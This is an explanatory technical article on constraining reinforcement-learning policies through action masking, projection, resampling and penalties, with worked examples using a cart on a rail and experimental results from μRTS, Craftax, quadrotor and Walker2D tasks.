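# Masking, projection, resampling and penalties as ways to constrain learned policies

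## What are the four ways of constraining a policy?

A learned policy is a rule, found by training instead of written by hand, that determines what a system does in each situation. For example, a policy might set the torques in a robot's joints or write text one word fragment at a time. Some outputs are off limits because a motor burns out above a certain torque, or because a program that reads a language model's output may crash on a missing bracket. Engineers have four main ways to keep a policy within such limits. They can remove forbidden actions before the policy draws one (masking), move a forbidden action to the nearest permitted one (projection), draw again until an action passes (resampling), or leave every action possible but penalize violations (penalties).

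The choice of mechanism matters because these policies learn from the results of their actions, so a mechanism that changes the actions also changes the training data. Two mechanisms can both keep a robot within its limits throughout training and still produce policies that behave differently.

### States, actions and the policy gradient

Much of the research comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Murphy (2024) describes the basic loop in *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent observes the *state* of its environment, its policy picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns the step a numerical *reward*. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Most policies discussed here are stochastic, meaning that in each state they give a probability distribution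 over actions, π(a | s), from which the agent samples.

A cart on a rail can illustrate most of the ideas. The action is the force on the cart, with positive values pushing it to the right. In the cart's current state, the policy draws the force from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but only forces from 1 to 2 are permitted.

Text generation fits the same framework. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one). The new state is the old one with that token appended. The model receives a single reward for hundreds of choices, when it emits the token that ends the text.

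To improve the policy, training nudges its parameters in the direction that raises the expected total reward J. For the cart the parameters are the mean and the spread of the bell curve; for a neural network they are its weights. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction:

∇J = E[ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

The first factor is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the chosen action is than the policy's average in that state. The second is the *score*, the gradient of the action's log-probability, which points towards parameters that make the action more likely. On the cart, the score with respect to the mean is the drawn force minus the mean. If the mean is 0, a draw of 1.4 has score 1.4, so the update raises the mean when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative.

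The formula contains no model of how carts or conversations work. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that it needs only the log-probabilities of the chosen actions, so a program can estimate it from samples alone. But those log-probabilities must be correct, and a constraint can make them wrong, because the system may execute a force that the bell curve did not produce, or one that it would have produced with a different probability.

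Probabilities sum to one, so raising some of them lowers others, and the score averages to zero under the policy. Han and Hu use this fact to show that subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided the baseline does not depend on the draw. A good baseline makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. The usual baseline is the value of the state, which is the reward expected from there on. Nobody knows that value exactly, so a second network, the *critic*, learns to estimate it. Some critics estimate the value of a state and an action together.

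Algorithms also differ in which policy's actions they learn from. On-policy methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimate the gradient from actions the current policy has just drawn, then collect new ones. Off-policy methods such as soft actor-critic (SAC) reuse past experience from a replay buffer, which makes them more sample-efficient (*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, 2026). The distinction is less clear for language models, because the software that generates the text and the software that computes the gradient give slightly different probabilities, and the generating copy of the model often lags behind the training copy. Han and Hu therefore call typical language-model training off-policy and describe the common correction, which is to weight each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities. A constraint can also make the probabilities used to sample actions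 differ from those used to compute the gradient.

### Three distinctions that are easy to blur

A limit on every action is a stronger demand than a limit on average cost. The cart has a limit on every action: each force must lie between 1 and 2. Much of safe reinforcement learning works instead with constrained Markov decision processes, in which a cost function c measures violations and the expected total must stay within a budget d:

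E[ Σ c(s, a) ] ≤ d

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a formulation that caps the expected number of visits to unsafe states, giving later visits less weight. A policy can meet this cap and still fail badly in one run out of a hundred if the other ninety-nine avoid unsafe states. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) describes state-wise constraints, which the policy must satisfy at every time step.

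In theory, a limit on every step is equivalent to a budget of zero violations. *FISAR* (2020) makes this conversion for tasks of finite length by counting 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise, and requiring the total to be at most 0. But Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025), in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, object that in practice algorithms for average budgets keep the long-run expected cost under a threshold without enforcing the limit at every step of training and deployment. That guarantee is wrong for a robot's torque limit, which must hold at every step.

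An engineer can also choose whether to apply the constraint during training, deployment, or both. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) accordingly compares methods on safety during training and after convergence, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term "provably safe" for methods with hard guarantees in both phases. A violation during training in a simulator wastes only computing time, so only safety in deployment may matter there, but on real hardware the first crash can end the experiment. If the engineer enforces the constraint only in deployment, the system may execute different actions from the ones that earned the policy its rewards in training. This applies, for example, to a language model trained without constrained decoding (masking, at each step, the tokens that cannot lead to a valid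 output) but deployed with it.

An action that the rules permit now is *viable* only if it also leaves at least one permitted continuation at every later step. When a car is doing 100 km/h ten metres from a wall, every position of the steering wheel is permitted, but none prevents the crash. Schoellig and colleagues point out that some states satisfy all the constraints and yet make a later violation unavoidable. Control theorists deal with this through control invariance. A set of states is control invariant if some allowed input can always keep the system inside it. The same problem occurs in text generation, where an opening bracket is a permitted next token in an arithmetic expression but can't be closed if it uses the last token before the length limit.

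If a constraint ignores viability, the system can reach a dead end where no action is permitted. Masking then leaves nothing to sample, projection has no target, and resampling never stops. Krasowski and colleagues avoid this by counting an action as verified safe only if every state it might lead to also has a verified safe action. By induction, a system that starts in a state with such an action can stay safe until the end of the episode. Their check never passes an unsafe action but may reject safe ones, so the permitted set is often smaller than the true safe set.

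### The mechanisms defined

The *feasible set* is the set of actions permitted in the current state. The *feasible mass*, Z, is the probability that an unconstrained draw from the policy lands in that set. For the cart, Z is the area under the bell curve between 1 and 2, which is 0.136.

*Masking* changes the distribution so that only feasible actions can come out. In its standard form it sets the probability of every infeasible action to zero and divides the rest by Z, so that they again sum to one:

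π_masked(a | s) = π(a | s) / Z for feasible a, and 0 otherwise

With a finite list of actions, this is a short calculation. With continuous actions, the result is a truncated distribution and Z becomes an integral. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) point out in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* that this integral is generally intractable. For a single interval like the cart's, though, it has an exact formula. Krasowski and colleagues also use "masking" for a linear rescaling that squeezes the whole action range into the feasible part.

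*Projection* lets the policy draw any action, then replaces an infeasible action with the nearest feasible one, which a solver finds by solving an optimisation problem. Feasible actions are left unchanged. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the feasible set is convex (without dents or holes), because then there is exactly one nearest point. A module that makes this sort of correction between the policy and the system is called a *safety filter*.

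*Resampling* also lets the policy draw freely, but discards infeasible actions and draws again. It needs only a test of whether an action is feasible, and it yields exactly the masked distribution. The chance of accepting a feasible action a on the first attempt is π(a | s). The chance of accepting it on the second is (1 − Z) · π(a | s), because the first attempt fails with probability 1 − Z. Summing over all attempts gives π(a | s) / Z. The average number of draws is 1/Z.

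*Replacement* is similar to resampling, but after one infeasible draw it substitutes a uniformly random feasible action or a fixed fallback action such as braking. Its running time is predictable. Krasowski and colleagues note that the fixed fallback is the only workable choice when there is no time to compute the whole feasible set.

A *penalty* leaves the action unchanged. Instead, the designer subtracts a cost for violations from the reward, or adds one to the training loss, relying on the policy to learn to avoid them. Penalties combine readily with the other mechanisms. Hung and colleagues, for example, use resampling but also penalise rejected draws, so that the policy moves towards the feasible set and needs fewer attempts.

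### The same bell curve under each mechanism

All the results for the cart follow from the normal distribution. Suppose the best force is 1.7 and training has not found it yet. The last column gives the share of executed forces that fall in the upper half of the feasible interval, where training has to find the best force.

| Mechanism | Forces that the cart executes | Mean | Share from 1.5 to 2 |
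|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Bell curve cut to [1, 2] and rescaled | 1.38 | 32% |
| Resampling | The same, after 7.4 draws on average | 1.38 | 32% |
| Projection | 84% exactly 1, 2% exactly 2, the rest between | 1.07 | 7% |
| Uniform replacement | 14% the policy's own draws, 86% uniform | 1.48 | 48% |
| Penalty, before any learning | The original bell curve, 86% infeasible | 0 | 4% |

Masking and resampling preserve the policy's relative preferences. Both the original curve and the truncated one are about 4.5 times as high at 1 as at 2, so exploration covers the whole interval but favours the edge nearer the old mean. The two methods differ only in how they draw an action from the truncated curve. Resampling takes more than twenty attempts for about one action in nineteen, although failed attempts use only computing time and don't wear the cart, because each action is tested before it is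 executed. The number of attempts grows quickly as Z shrinks, and would average about 760 if the feasible interval were [3, 4]. Masking would avoid those draws, but only 15% of its forces would fall in the upper half of that interval. Hung and colleagues warn of both problems and expect them mostly early in training, when a randomly initialised policy may be far from the feasible set.

Projection explores less than any other mechanism that guarantees a feasible force. Draws of −2, 0 and 0.9 all become a force of exactly 1, an effect Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*, and the cart applies that force in 84% of its trials. Because the best force is 1.7, most of those trials are wasted.

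Under uniform replacement, the executed forces are close to evenly spread, and the upper half gets more trials than under any other mechanism. But in 86% of the trials the force is chosen without regard to the policy's preferences, so what the policy has already learned about good forces has little effect on what the cart does. Krasowski and colleagues write that uniform replacement fosters exploration and discourages exploitation, the use of what the policy has learned. They add that replacement and projection both make the executed actions differ in distribution from the policy's own, which may cause problems for on-policy algorithms. With a fixed fallback, by contrast, 86% of the trials go to a single force.

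The penalty starts with the highest violation rate and is the only mechanism that relies on learning to reduce it. Moving the mean to 1.5, the centre of the interval, still leaves 62% of draws infeasible if the standard deviation stays at 1. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.25 as well lowers that to about 5%, which would satisfy an average budget of one violation in twenty but not a limit on every action. The narrower distribution also limits exploration, because it reduces variety among the feasible forces too. The early violations do provide first-hand data on what happens outside the limits, which is worth having in a simulator but seldom on hardware.

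All these differences arise because the policy puts little probability on feasible actions. If every mechanism uses the narrow curve around 1.5 instead, Z rises to 0.95. Resampling then needs 1.05 draws on average, projection and replacement intervene once in twenty-two actions, and the choice of mechanism hardly affects what the cart does.

The mechanisms differ on four measures. *Gradient signal* is whether the updates still point towards higher reward after the mechanism has altered the action or its probability. *Exploration* is which feasible actions the system tries, and how often. *Sample efficiency* is how many interactions with the environment the system needs to reach a given level of reward. *Final behaviour* is how much reward the trained policy collects, how often it breaks the limit, and whether either changes when someone switches the mechanism off.

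## What does masking do to learning when actions are discrete?

When a policy chooses from a finite list of actions, such as the moves in a game, the effect of a mask on the gradient is simple enough to work out by hand. The network gives each action a raw number, its *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. To mask an action, the program replaces its logit with a huge negative number before the softmax, which makes the action's probability effectively zero.

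Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through a case with four actions. All four logits are 1, so each action has probability 0.25. The policy draws the first action and receives a reward of 1. With no baseline, the gradient with respect to the four logits is

[0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]

An update in this direction raises the first logit and lowers the rest. Now suppose the rules forbid the third action. Once the program has replaced its logit with −100,000,000, the other three actions have probability 1/3 each, and the same draw gives

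[0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33]

Because the gradient for the forbidden action's logit is zero, experience in this state provides no learning signal about that action, which explains much of how masking both helps and harms learning.

Huang and Ontañón prove that the policy gradient theorem still applies when actions are masked. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is itself a differentiable policy, and the gradient computed through the mask is its ordinary policy gradient. The proof requires a mask that depends only on the state. It does not cover a rule such as "keep the ten most probable actions", because the set of kept actions can change abruptly as the parameters change. The result also applies only to the masked policy, not to the network used without its mask.

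### Leaving out the log Z term

A feasible action has probability π(a | s) / Z under the masked policy, so its score is

∇ log π_masked(a | s) = ∇ log π(a | s) − ∇ log Z(s)

In the four-action example, Z is 0.75 and ∇ log Z is [0.083, 0.083, −0.25, 0.083]. Subtracting this from the first vector gives the second. In *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Liang and colleagues (2023) derive the same correction as the sum of the gradients of the invalid actions' probabilities, divided by Z.

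A programmer can easily forget the second term by drawing actions from the masked distribution and then computing the score from the original one. Huang and Ontañón call this *naive masking*. It looks like a plain error, since the draws and the scores come from different distributions. But Z depends on the state and not on which action the policy drew, so the missing term contributes

E[ A(s, a) · ∇ log Z(s) ] = ∇ log Z(s) · E[ A(s, a) ]

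where the average runs over the masked policy's own draws. The advantage measures each action against that same average, so its mean is zero and the term vanishes. With exact advantages, naive masking therefore has the same expected gradient as correct masking.

In practice, though, advantages are never exact. Suppose every permitted action in the four-action example receives a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn and the correct gradient averages to zero. If the program uses the raw reward in place of the advantage, the naive gradient averages to [0.083, 0.083, −0.25, 0.083], which pushes the forbidden logit down. A reward of −1 would push it up. Subtracting a critic's estimate of the state's value removes the effect if the estimate is the correct value, 1, and leaves a fifth of it if the estimate is 0.8.

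Hou and colleagues argue that the naive gradient is valid and improves the masked and the original policy in parallel. Given the identity above, there should be little parallel improvement when the critic is accurate, because the extra push against invalid actions exists only while the critic underestimates the state's value. The push changes sign when the critic overestimates that value.

PPO adds a second problem because it makes several passes over each batch of data. It weights every sample by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and stops reinforcing an action once the ratio leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Under naive masking, that ratio equals the correct one multiplied by Z_new / Z_old. If Z rises from 0.5 to 0.65 while the masked policy stays the same, the ratio should be 1 but comes out as 1.3. PPO then stops reinforcing the good actions in the batch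 but still makes the bad ones less likely. Conversely, if Z halves while an action's probability before masking stays the same, the agent becomes twice as likely to take that action, but the ratio is still 1.

### Masks against penalties on growing maps

Huang and Ontañón tested these methods in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent had 200 steps to harvest resources, earning 1 point for each resource it picked up and 1 for each it brought to base. An action in μRTS has eight parts, the first of which selects the map cell whose unit should act. Usually only two cells held a unit that could take orders, so a random choice of cell was valid with probability 0.125 on a 4×4 map and 0.0034 on a 24×24 map.

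They trained PPO with four random seeds per condition. The mask covered the choice of unit and the choice of attack target, so the agent could still get other parts of a command wrong. In the penalty conditions, the agent chose freely and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. In the last condition, the agent trained with the mask and then played without it. The table gives the average return over the final ten episodes and, in brackets, the share of training that passed before the average return reached 40, if it did.

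| Method | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 40.0 (9%) | 40.0 (11%) | 40.0 (11%) | 40.0 (18%) |
| Naive masking | 59.6 (12%) | 40.0 (14%) | 40.0 (31%) | 38.5 (49%) |
| Penalty 0 | 30.3 (36%) | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Penalty 0.01 | 40.0 (14%) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Penalty 0.1 | 30.0 (51%) | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Penalty 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Mask removed after training | 33.5 (76%) | 25.9 (94%) | 17.3 | 17.4 |

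Penalties failed on every map larger than 4×4. On the largest map, the agent with no penalty picked a cell without a valid unit in about 198 of its 200 steps. With a penalty of 0.01 or 0.1 it almost never did so, yet it still collected less than one point per episode. Presumably it had settled on a command that drew no penalty and stopped the exploration it needed to learn about harvesting. The penalised agents did find a first reward fairly early, after 0.4% to 3.4% of training on the three larger maps, but masked agents found one after less than 0.1% and then kept finding more.

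Naive masking did surprisingly well. On the smallest map it beat correct masking because the agent also learned to cross to the far side and harvest there. But the policy changed far more between updates than in any other condition, as the drifting Z ratio would suggest, and on the largest map the agent took almost half of training to solve the task.

The 2020 experiment used four seeds on one harvesting task, so it can't show how large these gaps are elsewhere. The follow-up, *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021), used the full game, with combat and production, and varied how much the mask covered. Masking only the type of action (move, harvest, attack and so on) made little difference, but also masking the parameters, such as the direction of a move, improved play considerably. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is why others had found only modest benefits from masking in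 StarCraft II, where the standard research interface masks the type of command but not its arguments. A partial mask can leave the feasible mass, Z, small.

Penalties also do much better when few actions are invalid. In *Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC*, Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues trained matched PPO agents to assign computing tasks from moving vehicles to roadside servers. The agent chose among at most five servers or dropped the request. Up to 65% of the penalised agent's choices were invalid at first, but this fell to about 3%. The penalised agent took roughly 900,000 steps to level off, compared with 500,000 for the masked agent, and ended with a reward of 240 to 250, compared with 280. The penalty still hurt learning, but far less than on the μRTS maps.

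### How unmasked training suppresses valid actions

When Z is small, an unmasked agent wastes most of its draws. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem, which affects actions that are invalid in almost every state but essential in a few. Training lowers the probability of these actions in states where they are invalid. Because one network serves all states, this also lowers their probability in states the agent has not reached yet.

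Their example is a corridor that ends in a staircase. The agent can reach the goal only by choosing "descend", which works only on the staircase. At the start, all actions are equally likely. In the corridor, moving right brings the agent closer to the staircase, so updates raise the logit of "right". Trying to descend there achieves nothing, so updates lower the logit of "descend". A barely trained network represents the staircase much like any other square of the corridor, so these updates also lower the logit of "descend" on the staircase, and the agent is already unlikely to choose it on arrival.

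The theorem makes this precise for a policy whose logits are linear in some features φ(s), which stand for the activations in the last hidden layer of a network. Take an action a that is invalid in every state visited so far, and a state s* that the agent has not visited, where a is valid. The policy starts out uniform over n actions. Two conditions must hold throughout:

- In every visited state, each invalid action has a lower expected future reward than the best valid action, by some positive margin.
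- The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states, in the sense that φ(s*) · E[c(s) φ(s)] is positive. Here c(s) is the probability of a in state s multiplied by the size of its (negative) advantage.

Then, after T gradient steps,

π_T(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K_T) / n

K_T is the total drop in the logit of a at s*. Each step adds η φ(s*) · E[c(s) φ(s)] to K_T, where η is the learning rate.

Under the first condition, a has a negative advantage in every visited state, so each update moves its weights against the average visited features. Under the second condition, that movement lowers the logit of a at s*. The changes in all n logits sum to zero because the advantages average to zero. The other logits therefore rise in total by as much as this one falls, and the denominator of the softmax stays at or above its starting value. The probability of a is then at most its starting value times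 e^(−K_T).

The survival game Craftax has 43 actions, so each starts with a probability of 1/43, or 0.023. If K_T has reached 5 when the agent first sees a staircase, the probability of descending is at most 0.00016. On average, the agent would have to make at least 6,400 choices on a staircase to try descending once, compared with 43 for an untrained policy.

In their published abstract, Zabounidis and colleagues describe the decay as exponential in the number of gradient steps. Exponential decay requires each step to add at least some fixed amount to K_T, which the two conditions don't ensure. As the action becomes rare in the visited states, c(s) shrinks, so each step adds less to K_T. Under plain gradient ascent with bounded advantages, if s* has the same features as the visited states, K_T grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of steps, and the bound falls no faster than roughly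 one over the number of steps. Decay at that rate is still enough to make an action very unlikely after millions of updates.

Larger penalties make the problem worse, because they make the advantage of the invalid action more negative, which increases c(s). But the problem can occur without penalties, because the first condition requires only that invalid actions be worse than the best valid one. In Craftax, for example, invalid actions have no effect and earn no reward. The same process may have contributed to the μRTS results, since a cell becomes a valid choice only when a worker stands on it.

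One standard remedy is an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. An earlier version of the paper used this bonus to derive a lower bound on the action's probability, but in the published abstract Zabounidis and colleagues call the bonus reactive. It gives no direct update in states the agent has not visited, so it starts to oppose the suppression only after the agent arrives, when the probability is already very small. A mask prevents the suppression because it keeps the forbidden action's gradient at zero throughout the corridor.

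Measurements in Craftax fit this account. A player may descend only from a ladder, and only after killing at least eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability of descending when it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed under 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, it was between 0.5 and 1. But the unmasked agents recovered. Over a billion frames, the largest network reached a return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. In a simpler version of the game, the same network did slightly better without a mask, with a return of 19.2 against 18.9. Suppression seems mostly to slow these agents' learning, which matters much more in a short training run than in a long one.

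### Running the policy without its mask

Masking zeroes the gradient for the logits of invalid actions. This protects rare actions, but it also means that the network never learns which actions are forbidden. If the mask is missing at deployment, the logits of invalid actions may be high, because training never pushed them down. An engineer can omit the mask by accident, since SB3-Contrib's ready-made *Maskable PPO* fetches masks automatically during training but requires the user to supply them afterwards.

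How much return an agent loses when its mask is removed varies widely. In μRTS, after Huang and Ontañón removed the masks, agents kept most of their return on the smallest map but less than half on the two largest, where they picked an invalid unit in 150 to 165 of 200 steps. On those two maps, they still did far better than agents trained with penalties. In Craftax, where only five to eight of the 43 actions are valid in a typical state, Zabounidis and colleagues report that return fell to −0.9 for all three network types they tried, including the one that had scored 45.6 with its mask.

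They trace the collapse to the network's internal features. With masked training, the features in states where an action was valid correlated at about 0.8 or more with those in states where it was invalid, so the policy had little basis for telling the states apart. Their remedy, *feasibility classification*, attaches a small classifier for each action to the shared part of the network and trains it to predict whether that action is valid, using the true mask as the label. The agent still trains with the true mask, but at deployment the program masks every action whose predicted probability of being valid is 0.5 or less.

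With 43 actions, even a classifier that is 99% accurate per action would make at least one error in about a third of states, if errors were independent. Most of these errors do no harm, because the policy would not have chosen the action anyway. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore weight each classification error by how much it would change the policy's probabilities. With this weighting, the largest network scored 43.2 in Craftax under its predicted mask, compared with 21.2 with a standard loss that ignores the policy.

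The reported 2% loss compares the agent's return of 43.2 under the learned mask with the 43.9 of an agent that never had a mask. The same agent scored 48.8 under the true mask, so by that comparison it lost about 11%. If no mask will be available in deployment, the learned mask gives about the same final return as training without one, but it makes training steadier and provides an explicit list of predicted valid actions, which people can inspect and correct. The classifiers also raised the largest network's return from 45.6 to 48.8 when the true mask was available, but the two smaller networks showed no such gain.

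Other methods train the original policy to avoid invalid actions on its own. In *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) add the total probability of the invalid actions to the loss, a penalty proportional to 1 − Z. They use it for constraints that belong to the scheduling problem itself, such as the order of operations in a job. They keep an ordinary mask for machine breakdowns, which are external events that the policy has no use in learning. In their ablation, training with a mask gave steadier learning and a higher final reward than training without one. This doesn't show how well the penalised policy would do once its mask was removed.

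Hou and colleagues sample actions from the masked policy but optimise the original one, using importance weights to correct for the difference. For a valid action, the ratio of the original probability to the masked one is Z, the total probability that the original policy gives to valid actions. This variant did best in their μRTS experiments, even after they removed the mask, and they recommend it for most tasks. For more complex tasks, they recommend a combined objective that improves the masked policy while making invalid actions less likely.

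Keeping the mask still leaves a risk, because the set of valid actions can change after training. When Sayegh and colleagues cut server capacity and raised demand beyond anything in the training data, the masked agent's performance fell more than the penalised agent's. An attribution method that divides each decision among the input features gave 52% of the weight to features that determine feasibility in the masked agent, and 60% in the penalised one. With five seeds per agent and a spread of several points, that difference is suggestive at best. But both it and the correlations in Craftax fit the idea that training gives a policy less incentive to represent a constraint it never encounters.

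### Masks in Q-learning, and masks that are wrong

Some algorithms have no explicit policy to mask. Q-learning trains only a critic, Q(s, a), and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Krasowski and colleagues describe how a mask enters. The agent explores by drawing uniformly from the permitted actions and otherwise picks the best of them. The mask must also enter the learning target,

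r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, γ discounts the future, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs only over actions permitted in s′.

Leaving the mask out of the Q-learning target does more damage than leaving out the log Z term. A masked agent never tries forbidden actions, so experience never corrects its estimates of their Q-values. Suppose the permitted actions in the next state s′ have values 3 and 5, a forbidden one has an estimated value of 9, and γ is 0.9. The discounted future value should be 4.5, but an unmasked maximum makes it 8.1. The error then spreads to the value of the current state and the states before it. An algorithm that learns from a replay buffer must therefore store or recompute the mask for the next state as well as the current one.

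All of this assumes a correct mask. If the mask lets an invalid action through, the agent may try it, which is harmless in a game that ignores the move but may break a robot. If the mask blocks a valid action, training can't correct the mistake, because the agent never takes the action and the gradient for it is zero. When the blocked action is the only route to the goal, as on the staircase, the agent can never finish the task. Krasowski and colleagues warn that if a safety check can verify only one or a few actions efficiently, the agent has too little to explore and cannot learn properly.

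A mask can also block every action, for example when other units surround a game piece. Hou and colleagues recommend adding a "do nothing" action that is always valid. Without one, the usual implementation can fail silently. If every logit becomes the same large negative number, the softmax gives all actions equal probability, and the agent picks a forbidden action at random.

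## How can actions be masked when they are continuous?

When a network chooses among four actions, it outputs four logits, and a program can overwrite a forbidden action's logit. For the cart on the rail, the network outputs only a mean and a standard deviation. No output controls the force 0.9 alone, and changing the mean or standard deviation changes the density of every force. The program can still set the density to zero outside the feasible set, but beyond simple cases such as the cart's interval, there is usually no exact formula for the normalizing constant Z and no exact way to sample from the remaining distribution.

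Researchers address this problem in two ways. *Truncation* cuts the bell curve at the edge of the feasible set and samples numerically from what remains. *Remapping* keeps the bell curve intact and passes each draw through a function that maps the entire action space into the feasible set.

Remapping is easy if the feasible set is a box, with separate limits for each coordinate, because the program can rescale each coordinate separately. But coordinates often interact. A quadrotor moving in a vertical plane climbs according to the sum of its two thrusts and rotates according to their difference, so the safe pairs of thrusts form a slanted region that a box fits badly. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) tried boxes for this aircraft and often found no safe box. They propose three masks that work with other convex sets.

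### The ray mask and the generator mask

The *ray mask* pulls every action a towards the centre c of the feasible set, along the straight line between them:

a′ = c + (λ_feasible / λ_all) · (a − c)

Here λ_feasible is the distance from c to the edge of the feasible set in the direction of a, and λ_all is the distance from c to the edge of the action space in the same direction. An action on the edge of the action space maps to the edge of the feasible set, and an action halfway between c and the edge of the action space maps to the point halfway between c and the edge of the feasible set.

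Suppose the cart's motor can produce forces from −4 to 4. The centre of the feasible interval is 1.5, so the ray mask turns a draw of 0 into 1.36 and a draw of −2 into 1.18, whereas projection would turn both into 1. The ray mask also moves feasible draws, so 1.7 becomes 1.54, and the policy has to draw 2.5 to get 1.7. With the mean still at 0, about 95% of the executed forces lie between 1.19 and 1.59. Only 7% fall in the upper half of the interval, compared with 32% under truncation, so the policy can explore quite differently under the two approaches.

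Because the ray mask is one-to-one, the density of an executed action is the density of the original draw multiplied by a factor for how much the map squeezes space at that point. The factor depends on the feasible set and not on the policy's parameters, so it drops out of the score:

∇ log π′(a′ | s) = ∇ log π(a | s)

PPO can therefore treat the ray mask as part of the environment and keep its gradient formula unchanged. An algorithm that rewards the entropy of the executed actions needs the factor, because the policy can change that entropy by moving to regions that the map compresses by a different amount.

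The *generator mask* works for zonotopes, which are the shapes that a linear map can make from a cube. A zonotope contains every point c + Gβ for which all coordinates of β lie between −1 and 1, and the columns of the matrix G are its generators. The policy chooses β, and the system executes c + Gβ. If β has a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the action is also normal, and its score with respect to μ is

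Gᵀ(GΣGᵀ)⁻¹(a′ − c − Gμ)

This formula gives the ordinary score if G is square and invertible. With more generators than action coordinates, different choices of β can give the same action. Suppose the cart's force is 1.5 + 0.25β₁ + 0.25β₂, where β₁ and β₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The draws (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) both give a force of 1.7. The ordinary score for the first draw is (0.8, 0), which credits only β₁. The formula averages the ordinary score over all draws that produce 1.7, which gives (0.4, 0.4) for both. Both scores give the same expected gradient, but the averaged one is less noisy. Stolz and colleagues suspect that using the correct gradient may bring only a minor benefit in practice.

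Both masks assume that the original sample lies inside a box, but a normal distribution has no bounds, so implementations must either clip extreme samples to the edge of the box or squash the whole distribution into it. Clipping brings back a little action aliasing, because different samples outside the box can become the same action.

### The distributional mask and hit-and-run sampling

The *distributional mask* is truncation. To sample from the truncated curve, Stolz and colleagues use *hit-and-run*, a random walk inside the feasible set:

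1. Start at any feasible point.
2. Pick a random direction and find the two points where the line through the current point leaves the set.
3. Draw a new point from the policy's density along that segment. A bell curve restricted to a line is still a bell curve, so this is the cart's one-dimensional problem again.
4. Repeat from the new point.

Every point on the walk is feasible, however small Z is. But each step moves in only one direction, so the walk needs many steps before its position barely depends on where it started. Stolz and colleagues take N³ steps for an action with N coordinates, or 8 steps for two coordinates, 64 for four and 216 for six. Each step also requires two edge points, and finding an edge point of a zonotope means solving a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints). In their 2025 follow-up, Stolz and colleagues limit the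 guarantee for the cubic step count to reasonably round sets, meaning those whose smallest enclosing ball is at most about √N times as wide as the largest ball that fits inside.

The correct score includes the log Z term, as it does for discrete actions. The gradient of Z is intractable for zonotopes, so the 2024 version treats Z as a constant, which amounts to naive masking.

### Results on four control tasks

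Stolz and colleagues compared the masks with plain PPO and with uniform replacement, using ten seeds and tuning each method separately for each task. In Seeker, a point moves across a plane to a goal behind an obstacle. In two other tasks, the policy stabilises a quadrotor, with two inputs in the planar version and four in the 3D version. In Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot walks while the combined magnitude of its six joint commands stays below a limit, which imitates a weak battery. The table gives the average return after training, with the feasible share of the action space in brackets.

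| Method | Seeker (70%) | 2D quadrotor (28%) | 3D quadrotor (25%) | Walker2D (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run |

All three masks beat plain PPO in every task where they were tested, but replacement did about as well as the masks on the quadrotors. Stolz and colleagues infer from Seeker and the quadrotors that masks beat replacement when the share of actions that are feasible is not too small. Walker2D doesn't fit that pattern, since it has the smallest share and the ray mask scored eight times as much as replacement. The harm done by a random feasible action may matter more than the share. In the quadrotor tasks, any feasible action keeps the aircraft within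 a safe set of states, but random torques can easily make a walking robot fall.

Plain PPO scored so low on Walker2D because each episode ended at the first violation. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, PPO scored 2,178, but only 0.05% of its actions were feasible. The ray mask satisfied the limit with a return about a tenth lower than that, a difference much smaller than the spread between runs.

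The generator mask may have done worse than the ray mask on Walker2D because the zonotope had 36 generators, so the policy had to choose 36 numbers to control six joints. In preliminary runs with a cruder zonotope of 12 generators, the generator mask did better than the ray mask.

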